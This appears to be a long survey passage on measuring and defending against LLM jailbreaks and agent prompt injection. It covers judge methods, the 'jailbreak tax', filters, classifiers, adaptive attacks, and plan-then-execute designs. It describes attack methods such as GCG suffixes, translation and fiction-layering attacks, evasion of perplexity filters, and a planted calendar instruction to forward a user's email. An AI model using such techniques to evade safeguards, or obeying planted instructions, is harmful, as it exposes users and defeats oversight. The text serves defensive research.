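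Neither hypothesis predicts which strings will work. Ben-Tov and colleagues can estimate how universal a GCG suffix is from the attention it captures, but nobody has explained why those particular tokens capture so much. The gap in resistance between Llama 2 and Starling is also unexplained. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion weights, because interventions like these require white-box access.

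## How a jailbreak is judged to have succeeded

A chatbot only produces text, so someone has to read its reply to a jailbreak and decide whether the attack worked. Agent studies, by contrast, can often check whether an email was sent or a file was deleted. A chatbot jailbreak's reported success rate can depend more on how replies are judged than on the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on three open models and got a success rate of 96.0 percent with one scoring method and 2.7 percent with another.

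### Reading the replies by hand

Wei and colleagues used the label "unclear" for replies that were neither refusals nor on-topic answers, such as instructions for making a bath bomb when the user had asked how to make a bomb. Without this third label, such replies would have to be counted as either refusals or successful jailbreaks. Jailbroken answers often seemed informative and accurate to the researchers, but this was only an impression.

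Judging replies by hand is slow, and people don't always agree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses JailbreakQR, a set of 400 replies that three people each labelled as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but even the human labels contain some noise.

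### Refusal phrases and exact strings

The automatic method that takes the least computation is to search each reply for stock phrases of refusal. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, give a typical example: "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that". A program with "I'm sorry" on its list would score this reply as a refusal and any reply with no listed phrase as a successful jailbreak.

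An attacker might translate "Write a limerick about a teapot" into Zulu and send it to the model that has learned to refuse limericks. If the model just translates the request back into English, its reply contains no refusal phrase, so the program counts a success even though the attacker got no limerick. The program would make the opposite mistake if the model wrote the limerick and added "I'm sorry the last line doesn't quite rhyme", because it would count the reply as a refusal because of the words "I'm sorry".

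Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3. By the phrase list, the attack worked in 144 of 150 cases (96.0 percent). A judge model that also looked at the content of the answers found four successes (2.7 percent). Much of the gap arose because the phrase list counted mere translations of the request as successes. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

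One way to judge a jailbreak is to check whether the model produces an exact target string, as Zou and colleagues did with half of AdvBench. This test requires no interpretation, but it counts a model as having resisted even if it fully answers a harmful request in its own words.

### Models as judges

Most researchers now give the request and the reply to a second language model, which judges whether the jailbreak succeeded. HarmBench supplies a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to decide whether a reply is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. JailbreakBench, another public test set, gives a general-purpose model fixed instructions and asks for a yes or no.

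StrongREJECT breaks the verdict into parts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that a reply is useful to an attacker only if the model is both willing and able to help, and reports that earlier automatic judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Its judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

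$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625, which would pass the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used.

Mu compared six judges with human labels. Five of them needed an underlying model, and all five used the same one. It was uncensored because an ordinary model might refuse to process the harmful replies. On the JailbreakQR dataset, JADES agreed with people most often, at 92.3 percent, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5 percent and HarmBench at 88.3 percent. JailbreakBench did noticeably worse. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It comes from the same paper as JailbreakQR, which could have given it an advantage,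 but it also did best on a second dataset from the makers of a rival judge.

That second set contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. Human labelers marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge matched the human labels 85.5 percent of the time, but calling every reply a failure would have matched them 77.9 percent of the time. Mu's figures imply that the judge flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its verdicts would give a jailbreak success rate of 25.8 percent, compared with 22.1 percent from the human labels. The false positives and missed successes largely cancelled out, so the overall rate can be close to the human figure even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

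Which judge is more lenient can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. It gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7 percent, far higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did, but found no successes for DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. The StrongREJECT-style judge gave DeepInception 37.3 percent. They had no human labels for those replies, so it isn't clear which was wrong. Some of their attacks also used the judge's underlying model to write or improve prompts, which may have favoured those attacks.

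### The jailbreak tax

A judge model may recognise a detailed, confident answer without knowing whether it is correct. Checking instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and even an expert could not say how much better the answer would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or mathematics, then tried eight types of jailbreak and marked the answers. They define the tax as

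$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the jailbreak. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the strength of the attack.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the prompt, it solved only about 8 percent, a tax of 91 percent. The highest tax in the study was 92 percent. Some of the loss may have come from PAIR garbling the problems, and the researchers also ran a version in which PAIR was told not to change the question. Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban on maths restored full accuracy, so the ban itself had not damaged the model's ability. Attacks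 with similar success rates often had very different taxes.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded maths problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects. The model's own safety training made it refuse most of them, so the researchers didn't need to add an artificial ban. For comparison, they used versions about unicorns and magic potions, which are just as odd but harmless. PAIR and a related attack got past the refusals more than 99 percent of the time, and the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26 percent.

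Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax was lower for larger models, even at 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite a year later with Claude models. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, so no attacking model could garble it, and they kept the best score from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. They also tested much newer models.

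The loss in performance still depended on the task. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8 percent on the science questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0 percent on biology questions that mostly needed recall. GCG suffixes barely reduced performance on any model, presumably because they leave the question readable. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers as a safeguard, and for recent models that seems right.

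### How many tries

Most published rates count requests, not replies. A request counts as broken if any of the attacker's attempts on it succeeds, so the rate depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent after 10 attempts and about 92 percent after 50, since $0.95^{50}$ is about 0.08, even though the attack itself has not improved. A 5 percent chance per attempt is realistic for a current model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 5.7 percent chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon within one attempt on requests about chemical weapons.

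Real attempts are not independent, though, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If one request in 20 always worked and the other 19 never did, the average success rate would be 5 percent after one attempt and still 5 percent after fifty. Repeating a prompt also doesn't help if the model's settings make it give the same reply every time. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

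The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. JADES wrongly marked 5.8 percent of the failed replies in JailbreakQR as successes. If a judge made errors independently at that rate, it would report at least one false success in 50 harmless replies about 95 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because the errors probably cluster on certain kinds of reply. Still, a judge that is good enough for single replies may be useless for picking the best of 50.

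Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without a jailbreak. They took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused on a single try, sent them again unchanged, and collected 100 replies to each at an ordinary randomness setting. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase list, compared with 50 percent according to the StrongREJECT-style judge and about 42 percent in an informal reading by one of the researchers. Some of the replies that passed the phrase list were incoherent. Even so, one refusal was weak evidence that Llama 2 would refuse the same request next time.

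The number of tries can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 replies per request had a success rate of 64 percent, while DeepInception, allowed one, had a rate of 32 percent. When both could use at most five replies, DeepInception's rate was 66 percent and the rewriting attack's was 16 percent. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on success rates that are not comparable.

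Comparisons are fairer when attackers have the same budget. Jain and colleagues propose limiting how many times an attacker can run a model, and their tests allowed 513,000 runs, as many as Zou and colleagues had used. A budget in money is easier to interpret. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably, which was less than $300 for two of the four models tested. The industry group MLCommons compares a model's safety score under attack with its score on the same kind of test without an attack, much as Meade and colleagues did for GCG suffixes.

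### Refusing too much

None of these measures penalises a model for refusing everything. Llama-3.1-8B came close to doing so when requests were written in look-alike letters. *FORTRESS* (2025), which tests safeguards against misuse that threatens national security or public safety, says an ideal safeguard should resist jailbreaks without making the model less useful.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same type of harm. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. As an example with invented weights, if refusals counted double in an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67, one that answered everything would score 33, and one that handled 90 percent of each type of request correctly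 would score 90.

The index combines five tests, including a version of FORTRESS and one that applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scoring cleaner but excludes many of the borderline requests on which excessive refusal is hardest to define. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open models without any added safety filters, so a gap between the two groups may come from the filters as much as the models.

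### How serious a jailbreak is

A success rate gives the same weight to every harmful request the model answers, whether it explained how to steal a road sign or how to shut down a power station. Companies that receive reports of jailbreaks have to decide which to fix first, and so far they have mostly decided alone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it. He has a stake in this because he runs FAR.AI, which reports such findings.

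In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale works like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

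Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale earlier in the year, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
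- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if the scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops at CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the good answers has gained less.

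Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating therefore goes out of date as other tools improve, and assessors could easily disagree about what attackers can already do.

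0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects and how easily someone can adapt it to new subjects. A technique that worked on ten companies' chatbots would score well there but could still be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

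## Defences against jailbreaks and how they hold up

A developer can check or rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, change the model's weights so it refuses harmful requests more reliably, or run separate classifiers that can stop a conversation. These defences differ in how much computation they need and how many harmless requests they block or spoil.

### Filtering and rewriting prompts

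GCG suffixes usually look like garbled text, so a program can often spot them by measuring how unlikely the text is. Jain and colleagues did this with a language model, averaging the negative log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens:

$$\log\mathrm{ppl}(X)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $|X|$ is its number of tokens and ppl is its perplexity. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. It takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the tokens.

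Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token of an ordinary request has a probability of 0.1 and each token of a suffix has a probability of 0.0001. The request has a log-perplexity of 2.3 and the suffix has 9.2. A 30-token request with a 20-token suffix averages 5.1, which stands out. But if the attacker puts 480 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix, the average falls to 2.6. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that checks ten tokens at a time. Padding doesn't help the attacker here, because a window inside the suffix still scores 9.2.

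Each filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The windowed filter caught every GCG attack on five small open models. The basic filter did the same, except that it missed 1 percent of the attacks on one model.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to GCG's loss, so that the search looks for a suffix that is both effective and fluent:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

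GCG struggled to find suffixes that were both effective and fluent enough to pass the filters. With $\alpha$, the weight on fluency, at 0.1, almost all the attacks passed the basic filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the suffix no longer helped the attacker. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 made it more effective and harder to catch, but still only 32 percent of these attacks passed the windowed filter.

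The filter measures how unusual the wording is, not the content of the request, so plain harmful requests pass it. Fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scripts or false claims of authority, are also ordinary prose, and a threshold strict enough to catch them would block a great many ordinary users. On a set of harmless instructions, the basic filter already flagged 6.3 percent and the windowed one 8.9 percent. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to reject that many and suggested passing flagged prompts on to another defence.

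Paraphrasing could be that second defence. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each prompt, which usually removed the suffix but kept the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

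Paraphrasing mostly returned each model to its normal behaviour. This helped Vicuna a lot and Alpaca hardly at all, since Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. It would probably work less well against a role-play script, because the paraphrase would keep the role-play instructions. The defence needs a second model call for every prompt, and it lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10 percent, or 15 percent for Guanaco. An attacker with the paraphraser's weights can also attack the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama 2 return an exact copy of a ten-token adversarial string when they asked it to paraphrase.

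Another defence splits tokens into smaller pieces, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up the combinations that a suffix depends on. This reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 52 percent. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered without a suffix from 6 to 11 percent. Vicuna's refusals seem to have depended on the usual tokens too, which looks like a small case of mismatched generalization.

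### Training a model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist each attack. This is the standard defence for image classifiers, where one to five gradient computations can be enough to produce an attack. A single GCG suffix can take hours on several GPUs, so Jain and colleagues found it impractical to generate new ones at every training step. Instead, they used harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals, for up to a fifth of the training examples.

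One attempt at adversarial training did almost nothing against GCG, which still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. A second version also trained the model away from harmful answers, and the model began repeating "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. Both were weak tests of adversarial training because the model never trained on a suffix. Qi and colleagues didn't train on suffixes either, but when they taught Llama 2 to recover from the start of a harmful answer, GCG's success rate fell to under 20 percent.

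*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach. Its training changes the activations that lead to harmful text instead of teaching the model a particular refusal. If $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the activation after training, the loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\bigr)+c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

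The first term applies to harmful text and pushes the new activation at right angles to the old one. The second applies to harmless text and keeps the activation where it was. The constants $c_s$ and $c_r$ balance the two. A model trained this way tends to stop or produce nonsense partway through a harmful answer, however the attacker got it to start. The model takes no more compute to run than before, and the paper reported large drops in attack success with almost no decline in scores on general tests.

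### Classifiers on the input and output

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models, separate from the chatbot, that check its conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden, which might allow ordinary chemistry but forbid chemical weapons. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

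Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype classifier defence. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the test questions, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Compared with the model without classifiers, a revised version cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, refused 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's real traffic, and needed 23.7 percent more computing. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

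*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Checking replies separately can miss harmful content. If a prompt tells the chatbot to use harmless code words for chemicals, the reply on its own may look innocent.

The heavier classifier takes more compute, so the system first runs a lighter check on every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. Part of the saving comes from linear probes, which multiply the chatbot's own activations by learned weights and add up the results. The chatbot has already computed these activations, so a probe adds almost no work. If the lighter check takes 1 unit of compute, the heavier one takes 100, and 2 percent of conversations need both, the average is 3 units per conversation instead of 100.

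Cunningham and colleagues report that their system used a fortieth of the computation needed to run a computationally heavy classifier on all traffic, and refused 0.05 percent of real requests. It also held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have often tested new defences only against old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

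Their attacks all repeat one loop, in which the attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. They used four kinds:

- Gradient-based attacks work from the model's gradients, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, using the scores as its reward.
- Search attacks keep a pool of promising prompts and have a language model produce variations on them.
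- Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives the main automated results.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | over 95% |
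| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Changes the activations behind harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Flags suspicious text | Search | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Flags suspicious text | Search | over 90% |
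| Model Armor | Flags suspicious text | Search | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data distracts a model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | bypassed every time |
| MELON | Compares tool calls with and without the user's request | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Older, ready-made attacks succeeded far less often on AgentDojo, a standard test of injections against agents. They worked as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. PromptGuard did just as well in the test by He and colleagues.

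Many successful injections read like routine office messages. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. Repeating the user's request gave little protection against these because the agent was still trying to carry it out. Detectors had trouble because blocking such messages would also block many ordinary ones, and they already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Against the trained models, the attacks often imitated messages from the system.

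Human competitors were more successful than automated attacks. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the search attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded every time. They found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and attacks differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, a confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be broken at all and did not measure the effort required. They consider a defence inadequate if a few days of computing can defeat it, which is the usual standard in security research. A company running a chatbot may still gain a lot from a defence that makes attacks slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues accept that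 detectors help against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several did not solve the problem.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers were not among the 12, but they have also faced adaptive attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers. The search's only feedback was whether the system flagged each attempt. It triggers many flags, so a company that watches for accounts with repeated flags has a chance to stop it.

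### The argument that scale will not help

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not eliminate jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same objective still has a conflict that attackers can exploit. As evidence, they noted that the same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the prompts had to change.

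This argument has a gap, because a larger model may get better at satisfying all of the same objective, for instance by recognising that an instruction about how to open a reply is a trick. Developers can also change the objective, as OpenAI did with safe completions. Wei and colleagues allowed for such changes and suggested building human values into pretraining.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that making a model larger can create new weaknesses through mismatched generalization. Under this argument, larger models gain new abilities from pretraining, and nothing guarantees that safety training will extend to all of them. For example, the Base64 jailbreak worked on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

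Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An attacker can disguise a harmful request in any form the model understands, such as Base64, and a filter that can't decode that form will miss the request. People who label training data have the same problem. Models can also help attackers find disguises. When Wei's team asked Claude to invent a way of obscuring a request, it came up with Base64 by itself.

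### Scale and safeguards in 2026

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers usually compare resistance to jailbreaks with capability instead. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) plotted the results of a public attack competition against scores on a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

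Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, where a team times how long it takes to jailbreak each model. One model took about 10 minutes, and another released six months later took more than seven hours. He attributes the difference to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training, and says the team had seen no evidence that greater capability was the main cause.

A larger comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role play, encodings and fake earlier messages. It combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. The test requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, along with cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any one of these areas.

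| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks and 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks. Even when a search finds no jailbreak, its results can be used to estimate a minimum cost. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to pay for at least several hundred tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses a more detailed calculation to put the minimum for the two strongest models at about $14,000. These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

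The leading models from all four companies were highly capable, but their protection differed enormously, even between models from the same company. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable in every other area. Greater general capability would not easily explain such an uneven change. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They recommend combining input and output filters with probes and with monitors that read the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the final answer is encoded.

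DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how little protection a capable model's own refusals can provide. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found that it refused every plain harmful request, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98 and 100 percent of the time in every area tested. One was a public jailbreak for the previous version, used unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it can't fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

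Scores from the security company F5 show a similar spread. In July, F5 Labs (2026) found that the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38 and 53 percent, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. But in a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High ranked third with a score of 93.31.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model that shared the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although early versions of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version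 that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The benchmark measures refusals, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers or the model's own refusals would resist a jailbreak, but it shows that a newer model can lose refusals its predecessor had and that a developer can restore them quickly.

Wei and colleagues were therefore right that scale alone would not solve the problem. Protection now varies with the developer and the safeguards it adds, and highly capable models can be among the best or worst protected. There is weaker evidence for their suggestion that scale might make the problem worse. New abilities do create new ways to disguise requests, but Davies found a slightly positive overall trend, and Claude Fable 5 came first for both security and capability according to F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026).

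Their call for parity also needs some adjustment. It fits the small detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke well, but Anthropic's first check, which uses little compute, suggests that a safeguard doesn't have to be as large as the model. A probe reads the chatbot's own activations, so if the chatbot has decoded a hidden request, the probe may be able to use the result without decoding anything itself. It can still miss requests that the chatbot does not represent as harmful, a problem that harm detectors had in tests on small open models.

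### What still gets through

Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance. They left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which they say can be especially effective against the best-protected systems. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test, but most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked might have passed it too. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tested.

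More recent models still occasionally fail on a single attempt. Gray Swan reports the probability that one attempt, which may span several messages, breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A 1.4 percent success rate would still give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. But one success on one question is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse for every step of a long project.

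This difference helps reconcile the July leaderboard with a report from the same week. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns in tests. A model can fail such a test through a single successful attack and still have no known universal jailbreak. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with conversations of several turns and found that longer conversations can also change which models look safest.

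An attacker may not need a technical trick. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok initially refused, but the testers later got information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate.

Developers also concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few subjects. Davies cites a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Extending the same protection to every subject would make models refuse more harmless requests, and they already refuse many in biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless ones rose from about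 37 to 57 percent, which still left many unanswered. A classifier can refuse very little of a company's total traffic and still hinder biologists, because most users never ask about pathogens.

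## How agents are secured against harmful side effects

Defences against jailbreaks try to control what a model writes. With an agent, ordinary software carries out the tool calls, so developers can also program that software to refuse some of them. Researchers call this a system-level defence, and it can prevent harm even when an attack on the model succeeds.

### Side effects as changes of state

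Costa and colleagues treat all the data outside the conversation, such as mailboxes, files and account balances, as a single datastore. A tool $f$ takes the datastore $d$ and some arguments, and returns a datastore $d'$ along with a text result $r$:

In their threat model, Costa and colleagues treat the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted. The attacker can write some of the data that tools return, such as an email or a web page, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Anything the language model reads may fool it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same threat model and states that jailbreaks fall outside it, because the malicious instructions in a jailbreak come from a source the defence trusts.

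### Choosing the actions before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains why with the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can get an agent to do anything its user could.

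The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. For example, a customer service bot could send a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text planted in the company's data never reaches the model, but the bot can't do tasks that require reading results, such as summarising an inbox.

A more flexible design, called plan-then-execute, lets the model read data after it has committed to a list of tool calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation and written in its description that the assistant should forward the user's newest email to the stranger. An ordinary agent might read this and do so.

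With plan-then-execute, the model first writes a plan:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe, with the text to be filled in later.

The software carries out these two calls and no others. The model reads the planted instruction only when it fills in the email's text, and by then it can't change the address or add a call that fetches the newest email. But the instruction can affect the email's content. John Doe might receive an empty schedule, a meeting that doesn't exist or a link to the stranger's website.

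This weakness matters more when the email goes to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, based on other recent emails. The plan has to include searching the inbox and replying to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up something more sensitive and encode it in the reply, perhaps in invisible characters, while still following its plan exactly.

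The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, lets the agent plan as it goes. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, and the planning model can pass the variable on by name without seeing its contents.

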